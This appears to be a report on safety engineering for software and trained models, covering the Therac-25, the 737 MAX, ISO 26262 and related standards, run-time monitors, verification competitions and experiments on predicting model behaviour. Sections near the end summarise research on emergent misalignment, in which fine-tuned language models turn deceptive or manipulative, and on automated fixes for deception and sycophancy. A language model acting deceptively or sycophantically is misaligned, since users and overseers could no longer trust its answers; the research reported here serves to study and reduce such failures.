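Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Anyone who wants to delete the short routine two years later can then see which hazard it guards against. The top row is validation and the others are verification.

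Safety standards require more work when a software failure would be more dangerous. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 has four levels, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests the lowest for traffic lights and the highest for electronic flight controls.

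None of this guarantees a correct program. Tests could run every line of the Therac-25's code and still miss the counter bug, because the faulty line worked on 255 passes out of 256. But written requirements and test results do let an outsider find mistakes. AECL had produced very little of either when American regulators began asking for them. It eventually sent them data from tests of its repairs, and a reviewer noticed that the figures showed the opposite of what the company claimed. A technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The reviewer could spot the discrepancy only because somebody had recorded both the expected and the actual results.

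Process evidence also cannot show how often a program will fail. Regulators are in effect assuming that stricter development processes produce safer software. This is very plausible, but for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, nobody can confirm it for failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. As Leveson and Turner warned, companies may also do less for safety if they think meeting a standard fulfills their responsibility.

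### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

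Boeing's MCAS software met its requirements. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, but had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Under that assumption, the hazard was not serious enough to require a second sensor. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

A mistake of this kind at the top of the V affects everything below it. Programmers write code for the unsafe requirement, testers confirm that the code meets it, and the records are complete and correct. The rigour of the work depends on how serious people think the hazard is, so underestimating the hazard also weakens the checks that might have exposed the mistake.

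Yet the requirement was in writing, and a colleague could ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have cost little compared with losing an airliner. The 737 MAX therefore supports the organizational explanation much better than the Comet crash off Elba does.

Safety engineers did absorb software, in the sense that people now trust their lives to it every day with good results. The National Academies give a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so someone who took one flight a day would expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. This covers accidents from all causes, so software can account for only part of an already small risk. The record doesn't show how much the standards contributed, because aircraft also have backups, trained crews and investigators who examine every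 crash, and much of their software had already worked reliably on earlier flights.

### A component without a complete specification

The V fails near the bottom for the pedestrian detector, because engineers cannot divide the requirement to mark every pedestrian into conditions that a programmer writes and a tester checks one by one. They can trace the code that trains the detector, but the same code would train a bicycle detector. The National Academies conclude that most existing safeguards against software design faults are not generally compatible with technologies that are "not specification driven".

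Engineers then have to rely more on testing, and the earlier arithmetic shows how little testing can establish. If the detector makes no mistakes on 300,000 varied pictures of pedestrians, its makers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 100,000 on streets like those in the pictures. A car that processes ten pictures a second gets through 100,000 in less than three hours. Most single misses will be harmless because the next picture comes a tenth of a second later. But consecutive pictures of a man in a dark coat are nearly identical, so a detector that misses him in one may well miss him in all of them.

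Knight and Leveson's experiment also gives more reason to doubt that adding a second detector would help. Two detectors trained on similar pictures would be even less likely to differ in their mistakes than programs that 27 students wrote separately, and both would be most likely to fail on people who are hard to see.

The Therac-20 is a more encouraging precedent, because a simple circuit kept its faulty software from hurting anyone. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends a similar approach for trained models, treating them as unreliable components that engineers should surround with other protections. This worked for the Therac-20 because a circuit could detect the dangerous state without interpreting the treatment. In a car, a radar could similarly detect a solid object without identifying it.

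The history of software safety also weakens the premise that management can achieve little until a technology is properly understood. Engineers never found a way to measure very low failure rates in most critical programs, so regulators and companies controlled how developers worked, which is an organizational remedy for a technical problem. But developers could specify what a program should do, and even then their worst mistakes were often in the specifications. If trained components follow the same pattern, few of their accidents should come from bugs in the training code, and many from situations that nobody thought to include in the requirements or the data.

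## What safety standards require and trained models lack

A safety standard records what engineers think they need to know about a component before they let lives depend on it. Committees write standards by agreement, so including a requirement doesn't prove that meeting it prevents accidents. When a trained model can't meet a requirement, either engineers lack knowledge that matters or the committee wrote the requirement for a different kind of software.

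In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo in Canada made an early systematic attempt to find out which parts of the car industry's standard for electronic safety systems still made sense for a trained component.

### What ISO 26262 assumes

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D for the greatest risk. Each safety requirement inherits the grade of the hazard it guards against, and a higher grade requires stricter methods. Engineers then work down the V-shaped process and check each level of the design against the one above. Salay and colleagues, citing Spanfelner and others, note that this process assumes someone has completely specified what each component does, because otherwise nobody can trace the finished software back to the hazards.

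A training set breaks that assumption because it is only a sample. However many pictures a company collects, its pedestrian detector will have to process different ones in use. Training doesn't count as verification either, because it is designed to make the detector agree with the labelled pictures.

Salay and colleagues think it may be impossible in principle to specify completely what a pedestrian is. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture the categories people use, which a car has to recognise, and that examples have to supply the rest. If so, engineers may have no choice but to use machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

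The argument assumes that the car needs the human category. A car that uses radar to stop for every solid object doesn't need it, though few people would buy such a car. But nobody can specify a detector that is both safe and as selective as a human driver.

Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers can analyse the failures of a trained component with the methods they already have. Machine learning brings new faults, such as gaps in the training set or a badly chosen network layout, but these faults can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, and most software failures take that form too. A fault tree can include the event "detector misses a pedestrian" regardless of how the company made the detector. Engineers can't give that event a reliable probability, but they mostly couldn't do so for conventional programs either.

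The standard also has a gap that has little to do with specifications. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as harm from a malfunction, so it doesn't cover the danger to a driver who stops watching the road because she overestimates the car's abilities. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition that would cover this, which is a lesson from the human-factors age.

### How many of the usual checks still work

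The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques, and 34 of them apply to single units of software. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether engineers could use them on a trained component. Some work unchanged, such as testing with extreme input values. Others need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. About 40% of the 34 don't apply at all. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the figure as 40% of software safety methods, which is too broad because the count left out the techniques for connecting units. Salay and colleagues excluded those because they assumed that ordinary code would still connect the units.

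The 40% figure also overstates the problem. One of the lost techniques bans using the same variable name more than once, but a trained network has no variable names, so its makers lose nothing by skipping the rule. Salay and colleagues say the standard favours languages such as C and would also cause problems for other mature styles of programming. They suggest that it should require what each technique is meant to achieve, such as a design that is easier to understand, and leave the method open.

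In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) used a more useful measure. They considered two obstacles separately, that nobody can specify the component and that nobody can interpret its inner workings, and calculated how much of the standard's checking would remain usable under each one alone. They gave highly recommended methods double weight and averaged the results over the four grades of risk.

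| Obstacle | Reviews and analyses that still apply | Tests that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector has both problems, a combination that was not scored. A method must work despite each problem to be usable on the detector, so at most 26% of the reviews and analyses can be used. For tests, the share is between 49% and 52%, because one problem rules out 48% of them and the other rules out 3%.

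The table separates two obstacles that the technical-age argument tends to treat as one. A missing specification removes about half of the reviews and about half of the tests. Being unable to interpret the component removes three-quarters of the reviews but hardly any tests. If researchers learned to interpret trained networks, engineers could recover some of the lost checks even without a specification. People could inspect a pedestrian detector and notice bad reasoning because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. The percentages are rough, since they depend on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply.

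### Specifying the data

Engineers who can't specify the detector itself can at least specify the images used to train it. According to the 2025 National Academies report, a trained component's specification is its set of training examples, so designers should state how much data they need and how it must vary. They first list scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. They then train a trial version on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and extend the curve to estimate how many images they need to reach their target.

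*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York, sets out a detailed method of this kind. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. Engineers turn this into measurable requirements. The component must detect a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place each feature within five pixels of its true position. It must do this whatever the person's pose and across a stated range of lighting.

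Then they write requirements for the data:

- Relevance: the pictures come from cameras mounted as they will be on the car.
- Completeness: they cover all times of day, and both street lighting and headlights.
- Accuracy: people label each pedestrian's position by the part of the body closest to the road.
- Balance: no important group is scarce. In a data set used to predict kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men.

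The way data is labelled can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical model that made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Their method also requires a separate set of data for verification, much as the rule after the Comet crashes required a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

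An inspector can check all of these requirements, which is a real improvement on letting a company collect whatever pictures it can find. But the company could meet them all and still sell a detector that misses the man in the dark coat. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from such a component and what they manage to write down. They warn that leaving requirements implicit in the data is a particular problem for rare events, which include most accidents.

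A data set can serve as a specification only if the model behaves sensibly between its examples. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) proposes a way to check this. Engineers mix two neighbouring examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in proportions *α* and 1 − *α*. If *f* is the trained function, its output for the mixture, *f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂), should be close to the same mixture of its two outputs, *αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂). The engineers search for the *α* that makes the difference largest. If that difference is large, they collect a new example at that point and retrain the model.

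The mixing must use descriptions of the scene, such as the speed and position of each vehicle, because mixing two photographs pixel by pixel would produce a double exposure that no car's camera would take. Dietterich offers the check as a research proposal and says that existing methods may not scale to it.

Engineers can also search for failures directly. Dietterich reports a 2024 study of software that detects runways, in which only 0.6% of randomly chosen test cases fell in conditions where it failed. A search that concentrated on suspicious conditions raised this to 57%. In another study, from 2023, a program altered the paths of nearby vehicles in simulated traffic to provoke crashes, and collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the new cases reduced collisions, but 17.7% of the cases still ended in one. Dietterich notes that these scenes were far more dangerous than normal driving. Searching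 finds many more weaknesses than random testing, but engineers can't tell from the search how many they have missed.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 is a companion to ISO 26262 for cases in which nothing has broken. It covers foreseeable misuse, and sensors and algorithms that work as designed but not well enough. The detector that misses the man in the dark coat is an example. When the standard was still under development, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it dealt with such performance limits at the vehicle level and gave no rules for developing the software.

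The standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows what this means for a trained model. Engineers state an assumption *A* about the input and a guarantee *G* about the output. For the detector, *A* might be that a pedestrian is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and *G* that the detector marks her within half a second. Ideally, *G* would hold for every input that satisfies *A*. Nobody can prove that for all possible pictures, so the company tries to show that

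P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does.

This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the criterion is 99.5%, and the detector misses one in ten people in dark clothes at night and one in 10,000 other people. If people in dark clothes at night make up 1% of the test cases, the detector misses 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%, and passes. In a northern city in winter they might make up 10%, and the same detector would miss about 1% and fail. Burton concedes that for automated driving nobody can know these proportions perfectly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

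Acceptance criteria are a reasonable way to decide whether a detector is good enough on average. But they limit how often the detector may be wrong instead of specifying what it must do in each case, so they don't identify which pedestrians it will miss.

### Checks around the model

Some workarounds accept that the model will make mistakes and try to catch them. The simplest is a partial specification. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. An engineer can check this rule against everything the model marks as a pedestrian, which would remove some false alarms. It wouldn't help with pedestrians the model misses, because the rule can only reject marks the model has already made.

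A safety envelope is a set of actions that engineers already know to be safe, and the model may choose only among them. For instance, ordinary code could cap a self-driving car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance its sensors show to be clear. A trained planner could then choose any speed below the cap. This works well if the sensors measure the clear distance correctly. If another trained component estimates that distance, its errors carry over to the envelope.

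Salay and colleagues also recommend using redundant detectors with different designs and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. The method fails when the detectors miss the same person, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Run-time monitors check a model while it is working, and one kind uses the model's own confidence. The National Academies want that confidence to be calibrated, so that detections made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. But according to Mohseni and colleagues, the probabilities deep networks give don't fully represent their uncertainty, so nobody can rely on them to predict every failure.

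Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies point out that it is hard to build because engineers who manage to collect examples of unfamiliar things will usually want to train the model on them, which makes the examples familiar. Another difficulty is that a network learns only the features its task requires. In an experiment Dietterich describes, researchers trained a network on six classes of pictures and then showed it pictures from four new classes. Most of the new pictures stayed apart from the known classes in the network's internal representation, but some fell among the known classes, where a monitor could not distinguish them from familiar pictures. Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect everything new.

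A monitor can also check whether the car is still inside its operating domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways by day in good weather. A satellite receiver can confirm that the car is on a motorway. But the monitor may need computer vision to recognise fog, and computer vision makes mistakes. Engineers can estimate how often it is wrong only by assuming that their test cases resemble the conditions the car will meet, and they can't check that assumption before they sell the car.

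Monitors are still worth having. If a car detects something 100 metres ahead but can't identify it, the National Academies recommend that it slow down and approach carefully until it can. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but the car does have to detect that something is there.

Only two of these measures, the data requirements and the partial rules, supply any of the missing specification. The others rely on the surrounding system for safety, as Salay and colleagues intended. They recommended dropping the requirement of a complete specification for perception tasks. They also doubted that more data alone could make errors rare enough for the higher grades of hazard, so they wanted the standard to require protection against the remaining errors.

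### The position in 2025 and 2026

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is guidance written specifically for AI in series-production road vehicles. It covers harm from "output insufficiencies" (outputs that aren't good enough) as well as from design errors and hardware faults. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, data quality, protective measures in the design, verification and validation as the basis for an argument that the system is safe. The document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

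Such an argument is called a safety case. Under the common definition that AMLAS uses, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car will stop in time for people when it is driving below 50 kilometres an hour on city streets. One supporting claim would be that the detector misses less than a stated share of pedestrians, with test results as evidence. Another would be that the test pictures are representative of those streets.

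The second supporting claim is much harder to defend, and in a safety case the company has to write it down. A colleague or a regulator can then ask how many of the pictures show people in dark coats, even though nobody can check what rule the detector uses. This restores some of the outside scrutiny that written requirements made possible for conventional software. But a weak claim can also go unnoticed among hundreds of pages of strong ones, so the value of a safety case depends on how well people try to refute it.

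Aviation has been more cautious. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on guidance for trained components in aircraft and air traffic control. Its slides for a meeting with American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identify the same gap as the Waterloo researchers: engineers can't directly trace the design a machine has learned to what the aircraft needs. The draft guidance handles this with performance thresholds and limits on use. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Engineers can't use it for components that a hazard analysis puts above level C, the middle of aviation's five software levels.

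That limit excludes the jobs where failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers have the best record with conventional software, so their reluctance is good evidence that they think something important is missing. But the committee presents the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology and plans a second edition covering more kinds of learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. They hoped to publish in June 2026 but don't appear to have done so by early October.

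The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing binding rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and comments closed in March 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its separate technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations in which the human user may not be present.

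It is less clear whether anyone has applied any of this guidance to a certified product. Hawkins and colleagues left more complete examples of AMLAS to future case studies. ISO's document describes how a company can argue that its car is safe, but its publication doesn't show that any car has met it. The best candidate is an aircraft system that detects other traffic. In CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the manager of EASA's AI programme says the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuing safety checks in service. AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference that September doesn't mention its certification. If EASA has certified it, it did so before finishing its general rules.

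The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current trained components fall short of safety-critical standards. They reasoned that training tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones, so nobody can guarantee consistent performance across the whole operating domain.

### Language models without an operating domain

All of these methods start from a description of where the component will operate. A company can describe the streets its car will drive on, at least roughly. General-purpose language models, which answer questions, write programs and operate other software, have no such limits on their use, because people can type anything and keep finding new uses. Most of the guidance doesn't claim to cover them. AMLAS and the aviation draft focus on models trained on labelled examples for a set task, and EASA has left generative AI for later, according to Avionics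 and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

Without an operating domain, engineers can't write a useful assumption *A* for Burton's formula, and a failure rate measured on last month's questions may not hold for next month's. The guarantee *G* is also hard to specify. People mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but they may well disagree about whether an answer to a medical question is safe, since that depends on who reads it and what that person does next. Developers write rules of behaviour for their models, but in ordinary language that leaves much to judgement.

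A language model also resembles a design that Salay and colleagues advised ISO not to encourage, in which a single network steers a car from raw sensor data. They objected that this design has no stable parts that engineers can specify and test separately. Even if engineers identified parts inside the network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them.

Protections outside the model work best when the model acts through other software. If a company lets a language model pay its bills, a few lines of ordinary code can refuse any payment above £100 or to an unknown account, whatever the model's reason for making it. A circuit in the Therac-20 gave the same kind of protection by keeping the machine's faulty software from hurting anyone. This protection becomes less useful as the company lets the model do more, because engineers have to think of a limit for each new kind of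 action.

Simple protections are much less effective against harmful text. A program that blocks instructions for making a poison has to recognise them in any language or paraphrase, so it is usually another trained model with no complete specification. People can check a model's answers in some settings, but not in millions of private conversations.

Relying on the surrounding system for safety may therefore be enough for a slow vehicle on known roads or a language model with a few tightly limited powers, but not for a model that anyone can use for anything. A hospital that uses such a model only to draft letters, which a doctor then reads, has defined an operating domain and could write a safety case for that use. But the hospital would struggle to meet AMLAS's requirements for training data, because another company chose the data before anyone had planned this use.

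## Experiments on whether trained models can be specified and predicted

Engineers who say they don't understand trained models well enough may mean any of three things:

- There is no specification, because nobody has stated the right output for every input.
- There is no causal theory, because nobody can work out from a model's construction why it behaves as it does, or what a change will do to it.
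- There is no representative test, because the cases people test are unlike the cases the model meets in use.

A component can have one of these problems without the others. The Comet's cabin had a specification, and engineers had a theory of metal fatigue, but the test fuselage did not represent the aircraft in service. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but they could try it on patients like those they meant to treat.

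The problems also have different remedies. A company can often pay for a better test, so an accident that one would have prevented may well be organizational, but no company can buy a causal theory that doesn't exist yet. Controlled experiments help separate the problems because researchers can change one thing at a time.

### Fifty copies of one model

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They also took a larger model that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of pictures and ran its final stage of training 30 times, varying only the random choices in that stage.

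They tested all the copies on photographs from ImageNet, a widely used collection, and on altered versions of them. They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | Smaller model: average accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger model: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
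| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 smaller models scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. Their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures, and their ordinary scores did not predict which models would do better. Models with similar average scores could also make different mistakes. Any two of the smaller models gave different answers on about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

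D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if many different models satisfy it equally well, so that which one it produces depends on chance. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Suppose each infected person at first infects *β* others a day and stays infectious for *D* days. Early cases then grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. If that rate is 0.1 a day, *β* could be 0.3 and *D* 5 days, or *β* could be 0.15 and *D* 20 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

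They found the same pattern in models meant for real use. The performance of ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 copies of a language program judged the similarity of sentences about equally well, but the correlation between their assumptions about men's and women's jobs and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

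These experiments are mainly evidence about tests, despite the name. Pixelating a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so the researchers knew the right answer for every altered picture. The standard test couldn't distinguish the better copies of the model from the worse ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour each use requires.

All the smaller models did badly on pixelated pictures, losing about 56 percentage points on average. The standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points, so chance was also the smaller part of this problem. A company would have found most of the problem by testing any one copy on such pictures. It should still repeat these tests whenever it retrains a pedestrian detector, because the new version may miss different people even if its overall score stays the same.

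### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident and offered little explanation beyond a "malicious persona" that the model had learned from the code. People with a good causal theory of training might have expected the result.

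The effect doesn't depend on code. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues produced it with training data about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and showed that it was enough to train a small set of added parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), reported misaligned answers at rates of about 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject. Fine-tuning the same models on harmless examples rarely had this effect, so the content of the examples must have mattered.

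Predicting how badly a given model will react is much harder. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) combined eight models with thirteen sets of training data and found large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to model size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but other behaviours changed in different ways. The researchers trained each of the 104 combinations only once. Given the results of the experiment with 50 copies, some of those differences may well be due to the random seed.

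*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment, but the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to correct the models almost immediately. But when the researchers removed a superficial difference between the data sets without changing their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that some of the reported effect may come from such details and from how researchers measure it. These results are a reason to doubt how stable emergent misalignment is, but they don't make the models easier to predict.

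Researchers have since made progress on the causes. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to recognisable themes. In the replication with persona features, fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened others linked to refusing requests and responding to people in crisis. But most of the patterns that changed had no obvious connection with misbehaviour.

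A correlation between a pattern and bad behaviour doesn't prove that one causes the other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore intervened directly on a set of patterns taken from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, with matched random patterns as a control. The paper proposes that the narrow training uses a persona the model already contained. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* describes a related result by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar patterns in separately trained models and could use them to suppress misbehaviour across models.

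Such explanations would be more useful to a safety engineer if they predicted a model's behaviour before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. However, the researchers already knew that the training data was harmful and which questions they would ask. The result is the beginning of a causal theory, though still far less than engineers had for metal fatigue at the time of the Comet.

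### Rules that disagree with each other

Companies write down how their language models should behave. OpenAI, for example, publishes a detailed document called the Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well such rules determine what a model should do.

Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph, without caveats, to convince a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. They gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies. They scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against it) to 6 (strongly for it), and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores across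 models. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three other language-model runs as judges. The judges found all five answers non-compliant or ambiguous for 1.1% of 1,000 randomly drawn requests, and for 5.1% of 1,000 requests where the five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the fault is probably in the rules. They found direct contradictions. For example, when a request for information might serve honest research or cause harm, refusing it broke the rule to assume good intentions, and answering it broke a safety rule.

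The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, compared with the roughly 52% expected by chance given how often they flagged answers. One answer gave a parent a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy.

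This is the most direct evidence that language models lack a specification of the kind safety engineers need. The researchers wrote the requests to cause conflicts, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the models tested. Still, Zhang and colleagues examined the judges' disagreements and traced most of them to different readings of the rules rather than to oversights.

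A company can repair some of these defects by finding rules that contradict each other and deciding which takes priority, much as a government amends a law. If it knows about a contradiction and leaves it in place, the missing specification is partly an organizational failure. Clearer rules still wouldn't settle every case, because applying words such as "objective" and "harmful" requires judgement.

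### What verification tools can prove

For some networks, engineers can prove a requirement instead of testing it. A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement for the outputs. It tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set or to find an input that breaks it. The most common requirement for image classifiers is that small changes to a picture must not change the answer. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for a picture *x* with colour values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the tool tries to prove that

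*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*,

where *ε* is the largest change allowed. In one set of problems, each picture has 3,072 colour values, and each value can move by one step on a scale of 255. Even counting only whole steps, that allows 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Nobody could test them all, but a proof covers every one.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen tools for checking whether a neural network meets a stated requirement. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Two researchers at Stony Brook University came second with a tool that an AI programming assistant had helped them write in two months.

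The people who propose the problems choose ones they expect to be informative, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. For two small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, they left out pictures for which a counterexample was known or the proof was too easy. Each of these transformers has fewer than 80,000 parameters and classifies only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model.

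The changes are also small. One set of problems covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger changes make proofs harder. One network was trained to withstand changes of two steps on the colour scale. Its ordinary accuracy was 84%, and a tool could prove that its answer would stay correct under such changes for 66% of test pictures. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to 35%.

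The problem closest to the pedestrian detector uses a simplified object detector and pictures 52 pixels wide. The tool has to prove that the detector still finds the same object after any small change to a picture. Someone could apply this to a photograph of the man in the dark coat, and the proof would be useful, but the company would need his photograph first, and the proof wouldn't cover him in a different position or on a different street. Like other partial specifications, the requirement avoids defining a pedestrian, here by taking one labelled picture as given.

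Results are more encouraging when a network's inputs are quantities that people understand. One long-standing set of problems involves networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 artificial neurons and receives five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. Engineers can write requirements about ranges of those numbers, and tools can check whether the networks meet them. These networks can be at least partly specified even though they learned from data, as can a network trained to imitate a braking formula.

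Verification tools also need to be checked. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claim with a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and the fourth-placed tool did it 94 times. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Repair without a theory

Some properties of trained models are easy to predict. After 50 copies of an image classifier scored about 75.9%, anyone could predict that the next copy would score almost the same. Developers of large language models also use smaller training runs to estimate a planned model's average error. But like the acceptance criteria for cars, average error doesn't identify the people a detector will miss. An insurer can similarly predict how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones.

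People can also fix some failures without knowing exactly what causes them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as researchers to try to fix ten known failures of language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour, received scores on several benchmarks (standard tests) and tried again.

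The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

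The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods did better than the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. This comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and reported the best of about 150 attempts, while each human idea was tried once.

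The complete system of agents reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it, closing about 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons. In a more demanding trial, an agent tried to correct an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic's own models did the research and much of the checking, so independent replication would be valuable.

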